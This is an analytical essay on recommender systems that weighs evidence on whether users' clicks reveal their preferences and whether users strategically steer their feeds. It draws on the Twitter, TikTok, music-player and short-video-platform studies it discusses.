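Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, while an overlay hid them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

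Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. But users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher, which is not the clear preference we would expect if time spent were a good measure of preference. When Milli and colleagues looked at political tweets alone, users rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower.

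Both differences are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random ranked tweet would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time, or 45% if both were political. The algorithm had a larger effect on tone. Ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies.

This is roughly what one would expect if angry tweets tempted people the way chips do. But the audit compared two feeds rather than each person's clicks with her own ratings. The ranked feed might have disappointed people because Twitter predicted their behaviour badly, or because its formula gave too much weight to replies and people reply to tweets that annoy them. The chronological feed also had an advantage, since it contained only tweets from accounts the user had chosen to follow. Planning could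 also have contributed, if users avoided clicking on political tweets they liked for fear of being shown too many.

The audit also has the usual problems of sampling and surveys. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats. Each answered questions about some twenty tweets in a row, and although Milli and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, they can't rule out fatigue. The audit captured each feed at only a single moment.

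Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to build a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, more happiness and less political hostility overall than the ranked feed. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People may therefore want partisanship on reflection, and a platform that gave them what they want on reflection wouldn't necessarily produce a fairer debate.

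### Coins, clicks and declared interests

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia studied Americans aged 18 to 24 in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026). Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and respond instinctively. They then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, according to how much they wanted to see similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources but did not engage with such posts significantly more.

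Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people whose behaviour and statements disagreed, so they excluded the four who showed no gap. The 20 people in the final analysis therefore can't show how common the gap is.

The definition of a gap was also broad. A participant had one if she engaged with a kind of low-quality post to which she had given at most one coin. Someone who liked all eight posts equally and divided her ten coins as evenly as possible would give only one coin to at least two of the four low-quality posts. She would then count as having a gap if she had engaged with any post of those kinds.

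In the interviews, participants arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal news feed for an imagined person. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total Facebook engagement even less than random feeds did. This suggests that people can describe a feed very different from one ranked by popularity. But the exercise measures what they think someone else should see, which may be more high-minded than what they want for themselves. Two participants wanted to build a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, so they ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts.

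A choice can also misstate preference for reasons other than weak self-control. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines "considered preferences" as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. A person who opens a story because of a misleading headline lacks information, and a person who reads whatever is at the top of the page may not have noticed anything better.

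In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) compared clicks with declared interests in six months of logs from a working news app. For 77% of 698 users, the category they clicked on most was one they had declared an interest in. This is only moderately impressive, because pairing users with other people's declared interests gave a match 62% of the time. On average, only 23% of the categories that appeared in either a user's declared interests or her three most-clicked categories appeared in both.

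Some of this mismatch has causes other than inner conflict. The third of users whose clicks diverged most from their declared interests had a median of only two clicks, too few to show much about anyone's tastes. About 65% of clicks came through headline sections, so editors' choices probably mattered too. Park warns that a gap between what people say and what they click on is not automatically a failure of the system.

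### A reflective self that steers the feed

Shirali combines the two critiques of the naive model by giving the user both an impulsive self and a reflective self that plans. In one of his examples, a listener wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Her reflective self decides whether to start the music the platform offers, and her impulsive self then decides how long she listens. The platform's goal is to keep her listening as long as possible.

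Suppose the singer's music keeps a user listening for ten songs and calm music for four, but the singer's music is worth 0.4 to her and the calm music 0.6. If she accepts every offer, the platform gets more listening by offering the singer. To change that, she has to accept fewer than four in ten of the singer offers, because at that rate they average $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ songs each, the same as calm music. Each time she refuses, she gives up 0.4.

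How often she has to refuse the singer depends on other listeners. If enough of them share her tastes, the platform will start with calm music, and she won't have to refuse the singer at all. If most of them prefer the singer, the platform will start with the singer, and she has to show that her tastes are different. In the simplest case a single refusal is enough, because the singer's fans never refuse.

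She then gets nothing from the first offer and 0.6 from each later one, instead of 0.4 every time. These are the values from the earlier example, so refusing gives her a higher total only if her horizon is longer than three steps. A listener who looks further ahead than that refuses the first offer and gets 59.4 over 100 steps. One with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time and gets 40, and the gap grows by 0.2 with each further step.

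Two listeners with identical tastes, one with a horizon of 2.9 steps and the other with 3.1, will therefore leave opposite records. The first will wrongly appear to prefer the singer to calm music, and the second to have no use for the singer at all, even though she would have got 0.4 from the offer she refused. Correcting for impulse would lower the platform's estimate of how much a listener likes the singer, and correcting for planning would raise it, so the wrong correction would make the original error worse.

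Shirali also finds that a signal that takes a little effort to send can reduce the burden on the user. Suppose the listener can press a "not interested" button, which takes 0.02 in effort. The platform can now learn who she is from the button, so she no longer has to refuse every singer offer to show it. She can accept just under four in ten of them, which makes the first step worth $0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.02 = 0.14$ on average instead of 0. The horizon she needs falls from 3 steps to 2.3.

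The button helps less when the temptation is stronger. If the singer kept her listening for 40 songs instead of ten, she could accept only one singer offer in ten, and the horizon would fall only to 2.9 steps.

Steering is probably harder than this in real life, because Shirali assumes that the reflective self fully controls whether to start. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive self often decides to continue before the reflective self can influence the choice. A listener who lets the singer play because of habit can't refuse, however far ahead she would like to plan.

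### Which self is right?

Kleinberg and colleagues say that they adopt the perspective of the long-run, reflective self in their two-selves model. This is an assumption, and they allow that the guest may really have loved the chips. A person can be glad, on reflection, that she spent an evening watching silly videos.

People's statements may also describe who they would like to be. Adweek's *7 Things Netflix Knows About Your Viewing Habits* reports that Xavier Amatriain, an engineering director at Netflix, told *Wired* that the company looked beyond ratings to find programmes that viewers would actually watch. In the same interview, his colleague Gomez-Uribe said that people rate films like *Schindler's List* highly but may not want to watch one on a Wednesday night after a long day at work. Both measures could be right, since the rating may be an honest opinion of the film while the viewing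 shows what suits a tired person. Shirali's listener has similar tastes, since she may want to hear the singer for hours after work.

Other statements are careless, because a wrong answer has no consequences for the person. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) advises against treating a rating as a single variable that reflects the true degree of preference. Ratings can vary with the wording of the question, the person's mood, the available reference points and the time since they watched the film. A platform that asked the same person again a week later might record a different "stated preference".

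People may not prefer a feed even when it is based on their careful answers. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants added new preferences to their specifications and approved the revised versions, but did not prefer the feeds built from them. The paper attributes this to a failure in translating the preferences into a ranking, and some participants did complain that their feed emphasised the wrong things. But the same result could occur if people sincerely approve of descriptions that don't match what they enjoy.

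Kim and colleagues concede that true preferences may be impossible to ascertain, but argue that what people say after reflecting is still a better guide to them than what people do. That seems reasonable for someone who regrets her behaviour, but a mismatch between her clicks and her answers doesn't show regret. It is equally consistent with her clicking on what she prefers and then describing what she wishes she preferred.

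Settling the matter requires evidence other than clicks and ratings of individual posts. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some seemed happier. This supports treating reflective judgments as the true preferences, because people who truly valued what they did on social media should have missed it. But the experiments concern whole platforms, so an engineer can't use them to tell whether a user valued a particular angry tweet or only read it on impulse.

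## Do users plan ahead? The experiment and the surveys

A skip looks the same in a platform's logs whether the user dislikes the item or wants to keep similar items out of her feed. To find out whether people plan ahead, researchers therefore have to change what users expect from the future while keeping the current item the same. Cen and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a music player they built. Most of the other evidence comes from surveys that ask people whether they manage their feeds.

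### Why logs cannot settle the question

Over the 10 rounds of the cat-video example, clicking gains the user 1 immediately but loses her 1.8 later. If her choices are noisy, as in the logit model, she will click on about 31% of such videos.

An analyst who sees only the 31% can explain it in many ways. Let $g$ be the immediate gain from clicking, $L$ the future loss, and $\beta$ the weight she puts on the future, from 0 for a naive user to 1 for someone who counts it in full. If $P$ is the probability of a click, then

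$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = g - \beta L.$$

The click rate fixes the left side at −0.8, but it doesn't determine $g$ and $\beta$ separately. The table lists three users who fit the log exactly when $L$ is 1.8.

| Weight on the future | Immediate gain from a click | Click rate in the log | Click rate if clicks no longer affected the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 31% | 52% |
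| 1 | 1 | 31% | 73% |

One of these users dislikes cat videos and another likes them a lot. They would behave differently from each other only if something removed the future loss, such as a private mode that doesn't record clicks.

The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar analysed the general problem in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002). Whatever weight on the future an analyst assumes, some set of immediate utilities will fit the observed choices, so data on choices can't reveal the weight without a further assumption. One sufficient assumption, which economists call an exclusion restriction, is that some factor changes the future consequences of a choice but not its immediate utility.

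Algorithm updates rarely meet the condition, even though each one changes what users will see in future. An update also changes what they see now, so they may click differently because the items are different. Users who plan ahead but don't notice the update will carry on as before.

### A music player that ignored its listeners

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people through CloudResearch Connect, an online service that supplies study participants. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extremely far from the average. Of the remaining 657, 45% were 35 or younger, and about 70% used Spotify or a similar service at least a few times a week.

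The player had buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart a song. Each participant used it for two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random from 196 top songs across 16 genres, so nothing a participant did could affect which song came next.

Before the first session, half the participants read that the study was testing an algorithm that would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The other half read that the aim was to learn what music the general population likes. The promise of recommendations is the exclusion restriction, since it gives people a reason to plan ahead but doesn't change the songs.

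Before the second session, each participant also read one of three messages. Some read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest were only asked to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Combining the two descriptions of the study with the three messages gave six groups of about 110 people each.

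A naive user should ignore both the promise and the messages, while a strategic user should respond to both. The promise gives her recommendations to improve, and the messages show her which actions will improve them.

### What the messages and the promise changed

In the second session, people who read that likes counted pressed like or dislike on an average of 11.7 songs. People who read that listening time counted did so on 6.4. Compared with the group that learned nothing about the algorithm, the message about likes increased the number of ratings by 2.9 and the message about listening time reduced it by 3.0.

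The message about listening time didn't mention likes, so the drop suggests that the uninformed group assumed likes mattered, perhaps from experience with Spotify, and that the message led its readers to abandon that assumption. The share of people who rated at most one song was 15% in the uninformed group, 23% among those who read about listening time and 4% among those who read about likes.

This is strong evidence against exogeneity for explicit feedback. Everyone heard songs drawn at random from the same collection, yet a short message nearly doubled the number of ratings. A company that compared the two groups' ratings without knowing about the messages might conclude that one group had much stronger opinions about music.

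The promise of recommendations changed behaviour more broadly.

| Behaviour in the second session | Effect of the promise |
|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | 3.6 more |
| Skips within the first five seconds | 3.0 more |
| Other clicks, such as pausing or jumping ahead | 6.9 more |
| Typical listening time per song | About a quarter shorter |
| Variation in listening time between songs | About a quarter smaller |

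All five effects are statistically significant, but they aren't independent evidence. Someone who spends 24% less time on each song, as the paper's regression implies, hears about 31% more songs in five minutes and has more chances to rate one. The total number of ratings rose by about 48%, so the extra songs could account for much of the increase. Cen and colleagues also tested the share of songs heard that people rated. The promise did not raise it significantly, but both messages clearly changed it.

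The promise mostly affected people who were already active. About one participant in seven rated at most one song, with or without the promise, but the promise raised the share who rated more than 20 from 6% to 17%. Frequent users of music services rated 4.7 more songs because of it, and infrequent users rated 1.5 more. We would expect this difference if users plan ahead, since people who listen to more music should care more about finding it. But frequent users may also just find a music study more interesting.

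### The missing interaction

The messages had no significant effect on average listening time or on quick skips. Cen and colleagues expected that people who read that listening time counted would exaggerate, staying longer on songs they liked and leaving others sooner. Listening times varied more in this group and less in the group that read about likes, but neither difference was significant after correcting for testing many outcomes (p = 0.06 for both).

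The more important null result is that the promise and the messages did not significantly strengthen each other's effects. In the strategic model, a user who expects no recommendations has no reason to care whether the algorithm uses likes, so she should behave naively and ignore that information. Yet the message about likes increased ratings by about as much among people who expected no recommendations as among people who did.

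Cen and colleagues call this surprising. They suggest that people generally believe likes are the best way to shape recommendations, and so like more items when they have something to gain, regardless of the message. That could explain why the promise increased ratings in every group, but not why people who would get no recommendations responded to the messages.

Habit and helpfulness seem to me more likely explanations for that group. People who manage their recommendations on Spotify may do the same in a new player without asking whether it will benefit them, and Cen and colleagues allow for this kind of spillover.

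Others may have used whichever signal the study was recording because they wanted to help the researchers learn what the population likes. In both cases, behaviour depends on beliefs about the algorithm, which violates exogeneity, but users aren't giving anything up to get a better feed.

The experiment can't rule out an interaction either. For the message about likes, the margin of error on the interaction is larger than the effect of the message itself. So the message might have worked mainly on people who expected recommendations, and groups of 110 would be too small to show it.

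### Did anyone give up enjoyment?

Listeners may lose nothing by giving extra ratings, so only the shorter listening suggests that they gave something up. Cen and colleagues interpret the shorter listening as people sifting through songs to train the algorithm when they could have stayed with the ones they enjoyed.

But the promise may have made people pay more attention. Suppose a distracted listener plays songs she likes for 60 seconds and songs she dislikes for 30, and hears equal numbers of each. Her average is 45 seconds per song. If she becomes more alert and skips the songs she dislikes after 5 seconds, her average falls to 32.5 seconds, a drop of 28%, which is about as large as the drop in the experiment. Yet she is enjoying herself more, because she now spends 92% of the session on songs she likes, up from 67%.

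The variation in listening times is evidence against this explanation. The alert listener's times become more spread out, at 60 and 5 seconds instead of 60 and 30, but in the experiment the variation fell by about a quarter. That fits better with a listener who cuts every song short in roughly the same proportion, to about 43 seconds for the good ones and 22 for the bad. So people probably did leave songs they liked sooner than they otherwise would have.

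Even so, the sacrifice would be mild. The listener who cuts every song short still spends about two-thirds of her five minutes on songs she likes; she just hears less of each one. She may also enjoy finding out what comes next. A better test would compare, with and without the promise, how long people played the songs they liked, and ask them afterwards how much they enjoyed the session.

Once the analysis adjusts for behaviour in the first session, the promise of recommendations has almost no further effect on listening time in the second. So people who expected recommendations had been moving through songs faster from the start. They may have been training the algorithm or may have been more interested, and the timing doesn't show which.

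### Experimenter demand

Participants sometimes guess what a researcher hopes to find and behave accordingly, an effect psychologists call experimenter demand. A message saying that the algorithm will use likes could easily sound like a request for likes. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this can't be the main explanation.

They point out that each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so participants would have struggled to guess that the study was testing the promise of recommendations. Participants also weren't told which actions the algorithm used, yet the promise increased even clicks on the pause button and the progress bar, which no message mentioned. This is good evidence against the charge that people were following hints, but weaker evidence against the attention explanation, since an interested listener would also click on more things.

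They also note that messages about one behaviour changed others. The drop in ratings after the message about listening time supports this well. Their other example is that the message about likes changed the variation in listening time. They call this change statistically significant, but they report in their results section that it isn't after the correction.

Their remaining argument is that younger and older people responded differently, which a shared wish to please the researchers would not explain. The promise led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more quick skips and older ones to make 1.3 more, a significant difference. But both age groups gave more ratings, and the difference between the groups on that measure could easily be due to chance. Younger people might also try to please a researcher differently from older people.

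Demand effects in the narrow sense therefore seem unlikely to explain all of the results. There is good evidence that people adjust their explicit feedback based on what they believe about an algorithm, and suggestive evidence that they will listen differently to get better recommendations.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment in 2025 or 2026. The February 2026 version of *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* still cites a single large experiment, alongside interview studies, as evidence that people tailor their own feeds. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) includes a follow-up survey about strategic behaviour, which compares people with "digital twins", AI models that imitate them. The survey relies on self-reports, so it doesn't replicate the experiment.

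### What people report

Three surveys asked users about their behaviour on real platforms. One came at the end of the music experiment, and another is in the paper by Haupt and colleagues on users with minority tastes. The third is in Dong's (2025) master's dissertation, *The Bidirectional Domestication Game*, which is about Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app often compared to Instagram.

| Survey | Respondents | Share who try to influence recommendations |
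|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Participants in the music experiment | 47% |
| Haupt and colleagues | 100 US TikTok users | About 60% |
| Dong | 280 Xiaohongshu users | 94% |

The figures differ so much partly because the surveys counted different things. The music participants answered an open question about whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and it was supposed to count only people who clearly expected their actions to affect later recommendations and changed their behaviour as a result. The 47% is the average of the ten sessions. Their standard deviation was 19 percentage points, so a typical session could have put the share anywhere from 28% to 66% for the same answers.

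The question asked whether people *ever* do this and gave examples, such as avoiding an advertisement for fear of getting more like it. It also followed an experiment in which most people had just read about how an algorithm learns. If 47% of users plan one in every hundred actions, planning affects only about one in 200 actions in the platform's log.

An earlier draft by Cen and colleagues reported that 60% of participants strategised. The draft's introduction explains that this figure refers to people who had been promised recommendations and said they strategised during the experiment. It therefore measures something different from the 47%, which refers to what people do elsewhere.

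Haupt and colleagues ran their survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, in December 2022 and January 2023. They received 118 responses and analysed the 100 complete ones. About half of the respondents were between 40 and 69, much older than TikTok's typical audience. Even in a representative sample of 100 people, a figure of 60% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

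The bigger problem is that the researchers counted people as curating their feed if they liked videos, followed accounts or pressed "not interested" to guide the algorithm, or if they made sure to watch what they wanted to see more of. Many of these people may not be misstating their tastes. A person who watches cooking videos because she likes them, and is glad that more will follow, leaves the same record as a naive user. Some respondents did report watching videos they disliked in order to influence the algorithm, which a naive user wouldn't do, but the paper doesn't give their number.

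A better question in the same survey asked people whether they would behave differently if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing. Such a mode would make the change that separates the three users in the cat-video table, because the videos would stay the same and only their consequences would disappear. Nine people said they would watch things that would otherwise clog their feed, and another nine said they would explore more. Haupt and colleagues connect both reasons to planning. Ten more said they would watch things they didn't want to be associated with, while 59 said they wouldn't change anything.

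About 60 people said they curate, but only 18 gave a feed-related reason to behave differently if curating became impossible. The gap makes sense if most curators mainly watch and like what they enjoy. It is a rough estimate, because people are bad at predicting their own behaviour and because 14 of the 59 said they would change nothing since they wanted to keep their feed personalised. Those 14 may have been thinking more about the drawbacks of private mode than about how they would use it.

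For the Xiaohongshu survey, Dong recruited people through personal contacts and asked them to pass the questionnaire on. Of the 394 who opened it, 280 gave valid answers. About 79% used the app every day, so the sample largely leaves out casual users and people who had given up on the app. The 94% also covers tactics ranging from liking a post to clicking at random to confuse the algorithm. Respondents reported using the cooperative tactics more often than the evasive ones, with averages of 3.1 and 2.6 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often").

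Satisfied users reported slightly more evasion of the algorithm than dissatisfied users. Dong suggests that evasion may make users happier by improving their feeds, although a survey taken at one time can't show which came first. The dissertation's regression table shows that people who worry that the algorithm narrows what they see use evasive tactics significantly more, but Dong writes in the conclusion that this worry had no significant influence.

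All three surveys depend on people knowing how they behave, and the music experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do. Participants who said they hadn't changed their behaviour between sessions still rated 2.1 more songs after the message about likes and 3.4 fewer after the message about listening time. These effects did not differ significantly from those among people who said they had changed. Cen and colleagues take this as a sign that people may strategise without realising it. If so, surveys could miss some planning as well as exaggerate it.

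People can also be wrong about themselves in flattering ways. In one study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, 300 people said that an article's source mattered to them when they shared news, but their choices showed no preference for trustworthy sources. People who like to think they control their feeds might overstate their tactics in the same way.

### What people think the algorithm does

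To find out how people think the algorithm works, Haupt and colleagues asked TikTok users which of several videos, none about sport, they would watch to get more sports content. Most chose videos about beard-cutting or weight loss. To get less make-up content, most chose American football or weightlifting. More than half explained their choices by gender, while only about 10% mentioned how similar the content was.

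These users assume that TikTok groups videos by the kind of person who watches them, which is a reasonable guess about a system that learns from many people's records at once. Other theories are more doubtful. One respondent talked about topics near her phone, hoping to see them in her feed. Another repeatedly opened and closed videos on a neglected topic, adding "I don't know if that actually works but it seems to".

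Xiaohongshu users exchange tips, such as liking at least one post in every session. In Dong's survey, people who felt they understood the algorithm better also reported more cooperative tactics. But the survey measured their confidence, not knowledge, and Dong cites a warning from earlier research that people who know more about algorithms may overestimate their control.

### Why they do it

Many people want to keep one kind of content from taking over their feed. One music participant doesn't press "like" on a song she enjoys if it is the only one she enjoys by that artist. Among the Xiaohongshu users who tried to influence their feeds, 46% said they worried about being confined to a narrow range of content. The cat-lover has the same motive, and it leads a platform to underestimate how much people like something.

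Other users try to help the algorithm but can end up misleading it. Two music participants gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they didn't much like because they wanted more rock or punk. One explained, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". The thumbs-up overstated how much they liked the song, though it correctly reflected the genre they wanted. A TikTok user watched videos in the "correct" category to the end, even if they didn't interest her. This took time she could have spent on something she enjoyed, so it's a clearer case of giving up immediate utility than an insincere like.

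People hide some of their activity for privacy. Some music participants open embarrassing searches in a private browser window, and several keep separate accounts so that a friend's link won't affect their recommendations. These tactics mostly leave gaps in the record, which are less misleading than false likes. A separate account may give the platform a more accurate record of one side of a person's taste.

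Some users who seem to be hiding something aren't planning ahead. Haupt and colleagues list a shop worker who avoids videos about retail as an example of someone hiding part of their identity from TikTok. But the worker said they didn't want to see work-related content in their free time. That is a preference, and a naive user who shared it would skip the same videos.

A few people try to be unpredictable. To avoid being pigeonholed, one YouTube user presses "like" on videos she doesn't enjoy and "dislike" on ones she does, and leaves videos playing while she is out of the room. She finds what she wants to watch through her subscriptions. Her likes are useless as evidence of her taste, and a platform that reversed likes and dislikes to correct for her tactics would misread everyone who uses the buttons sincerely.

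Some users have goals beyond their own feeds. Li and colleagues describe earlier research on TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared, partly to resist what they saw as the suppression of marginalised groups. In a survey of 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people see. Someone who likes a post only to spread it isn't planning for her own future recommendations, so she doesn't fit the definition of a strategic user. But her like still depends on how she thinks the algorithm works, and a platform that treats it as a sign of her taste will show her more posts she may not want.

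## Does steering the feed matter on working platforms?

Many people try to steer their feeds, but this doesn't show that steering works or that it harms platforms. A user gains from steering only if the feed responds enough to outweigh what she gives up. The platform loses only if it makes a bad decision based on the records she distorted. Either can happen without the other. A feed might respond well to a few careful users whose records barely affect the platform's overall data, or a million people might follow a useless tip and spoil that data.

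### How far TikTok's feed responds

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, measured how TikTok's main feed responds to what an account does. They ran the mobile app on simulated Android phones operated by software instead of a user. To train an account on a topic, the software searched for the topic and watched 25 results. It then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching every on-topic video to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds.

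The feed responded strongly to training. Cooking made up 44.5% of the videos shown to the account trained on it, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting the shares were 44.5% and 1.5%, and for fitness 38% and 1.5%.

Kaplan and colleagues then copied the trained accounts. They recorded the viewing data that the app had sent to TikTok for each account, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it again. In a check, TikTok showed the copies about as much cooking content as the original. The researchers could then make accounts with the same history behave differently and compare the results. In a first test, copies of a cooking account went through another 200 videos each.

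| What the copies did with cooking videos | Cooking's share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure wasn't significantly different from the share for an untrained account. In ten of 15 further runs (five per topic), the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. In the other five runs, the two didn't differ significantly.

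These figures give a rough idea of when steering pays. Suppose a user gets $c$ from each cooking video she watches, $o$ from each other video, and nothing from a video she skips. Over 200 videos, her totals are

$$\text{watch: } 61c + 139o, \qquad \text{skip: } 168o, \qquad \text{watch and press: } 9.5c + 190.5o.$$

Skipping is better than watching only if $29o > 61c$, so other videos have to be worth more than twice as much to her as cooking videos. Pressing the button is better than watching whenever other videos are worth more to her than cooking videos, ignoring the effort of about ten presses. She can enjoy each cooking video before pressing the button and still get fewer of them. Shirali predicts this kind of advantage for a signal that takes little effort.

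The estimate covers only 200 videos, and a longer-lasting effect would make both tactics more worthwhile. The test accounts also had no other interests, whereas a real user could watch something else she liked and get better replacements. Each figure comes from treating every cooking video the same way, so the study doesn't contradict the earlier argument that a single click hardly changes a feed.

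### Why a rejected topic comes back

In the last part of the study, half of the accounts that had been rejecting a topic started watching it again, while the other half kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues call it a "relapse" if the accounts that started watching again then got significantly more of the topic.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "not interested" |
|---|---|---|
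| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The table may miss smaller relapses. With 200 videos per account, a topic that appeared 10 times in one feed had to appear about 25 times in the other for the difference to count. The button may prevent relapses partly by leaving the account few on-topic videos to watch.

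News coverage made the button sound less effective than this. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reported that feedback works only temporarily unless users keep repeating it. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) reported that rejected topics may return within minutes after users stop pressing. But when the accounts stopped pressing the button, they also went back to watching the topic, and a user who had changed her mind would want the feed to respond to that. The study didn't test what happens when someone presses the button for a while and then only skips videos on the topic. It also didn't ask users how much control they think they have, although the Ars Technica headline compares that with the control they actually have.

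A gambler who is trying to quit might reject betting videos for a week and then watch a few on a bad evening. In a third of the runs, renewed watching brought the topic back even though the account had rejected it throughout the previous 200 videos. Watching gives positive feedback with no extra effort, while marking a video "not interested" takes a long press or a trip through the share menu each time. In terms of the two-selves model, this makes it easier for her impulsive self to give feedback than for her reflective self.

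### Planning on false beliefs

Real users are less persistent than Kaplan and colleagues' software, and some platforms may respond less to steering. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, an earlier audit of YouTube with 22,722 volunteers, tested four controls: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" and removing a video from the watch history. Mozilla found that each reduced unwanted recommendations only slightly. Many of the people it surveyed said they steered by trial and error, with limited success, and some logged out or opened new accounts.

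So a user can behave strategically and end up worse off than a naive user. Suppose the cat-lover skips every cat video because she thinks one click would fill her feed with them, when a click has almost no effect. Each time, she misses a video she would have enjoyed, and in the platform's records she looks like someone who dislikes cats.

Tactics that don't work for the user can still hurt the platform, because it may learn something the user didn't intend. The TikTok users who would watch beard-cutting videos to get more sport will probably get more beard-cutting. A useless tactic is harmless to the platform only when the feed doesn't respond to it, as when someone talks near her phone to change her recommendations, if the phone isn't listening.

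Platforms also use each person's logs to predict how a new algorithm would perform and to train the parts of the model that all users share. A tactic too weak to change one person's feed may still bias these calculations if a million people adopt it. Li and colleagues mention that algorithms may misinterpret strategic behaviour and become less accurate, but evidence of the size of this effect on working platforms is hard to find.

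### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

The closest field evidence comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), which studied a bedtime campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos for the platform in spring 2022, telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For eight days, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user after they had received one reminder.

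Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder to go to bed, compared with 2% of the second. The first group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the second, and 2.18% more overall. The increase in total use faded after about six weeks, but night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

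Luo and colleagues think the campaign retrained the algorithm. In their account, the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content to find out whether they liked it. The reminders gave these users something to respond to, and the algorithm then recommended more related content. The mix of content in the feed changed. The share of gaming videos, for example, rose from about 3.9% to 4.1% and stayed there for the next eight weeks. The categories that gained most were generally those that celebrity fans had already been getting.

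This is evidence that altered behaviour spreads through the system, but not that users plan it. A naive user who watched the reminder because she liked the actor would have given the algorithm the same data. The experiment is relevant to planning only by analogy, since if an unplanned response can change a feed for weeks, a planned one might too.

Even the retraining explanation is open to doubt. Users on this platform get about 400 recommendations a day, so the boost supplied at most one of the roughly 3,200 videos recommended to each user over the eight days. The algorithm would have to learn a surprising amount from one response, unless that response led it to recommend a few more celebrity videos and the responses to those led to still more.

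Habit could explain much of the same evidence. People who stayed up late during the campaign may have kept doing so. The platform's ranking uses the time of day, so later viewing could change the mix of videos even if the algorithm had learned nothing new about anyone's tastes. That might also explain why gaming gained more than celebrity entertainment, whose share rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would only repeat old viewing patterns, but a new habit of staying up late would change them.

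They also point out that celebrity content increased most among users who had previously received a moderate amount of it, as their theory predicts. But the differences between these users and the others were not statistically significant.

The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect, which shows that ignoring how a system learns can lead to bad forecasts. It is less clear whether this bad forecast cost the platform money, because the platform earns money from the time people spend on it. Luo and colleagues interpret the extra viewing as a better match between videos and preferences, which is the naive model's third claim. But someone still watching at 3 a.m. may regret the extra viewing, and Luo and colleagues leave the effect on users' welfare open.

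### Steering other people's feeds

Planning could affect a platform much more if many users coordinate. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata model groups who engage with content to promote it to others. Some readers on TikTok have done this for marginalised authors whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses.

The platform in this model keeps only the patterns in people's ratings whose strength (technically, singular value) is above some threshold. If $n$ people each rate the same item 1 and everything else 0, and nobody else rates that item, their pattern has a strength of $\sqrt{n}$.

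Suppose 100 people like only a popular film and four people like only a niche film. The two patterns have strengths of 10 and 2. If the threshold is 3, the platform drops the niche pattern and recommends the popular film to all 104 people.

Now suppose 25 fans of the popular film rate the niche film 0.8, although they don't care for it. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 3.9, so the platform keeps the pattern and the four fans of the niche film get their film. The 25 helpers still get the popular film, because they rated it higher. If they had rated the niche film above 1, they would have got that film instead.

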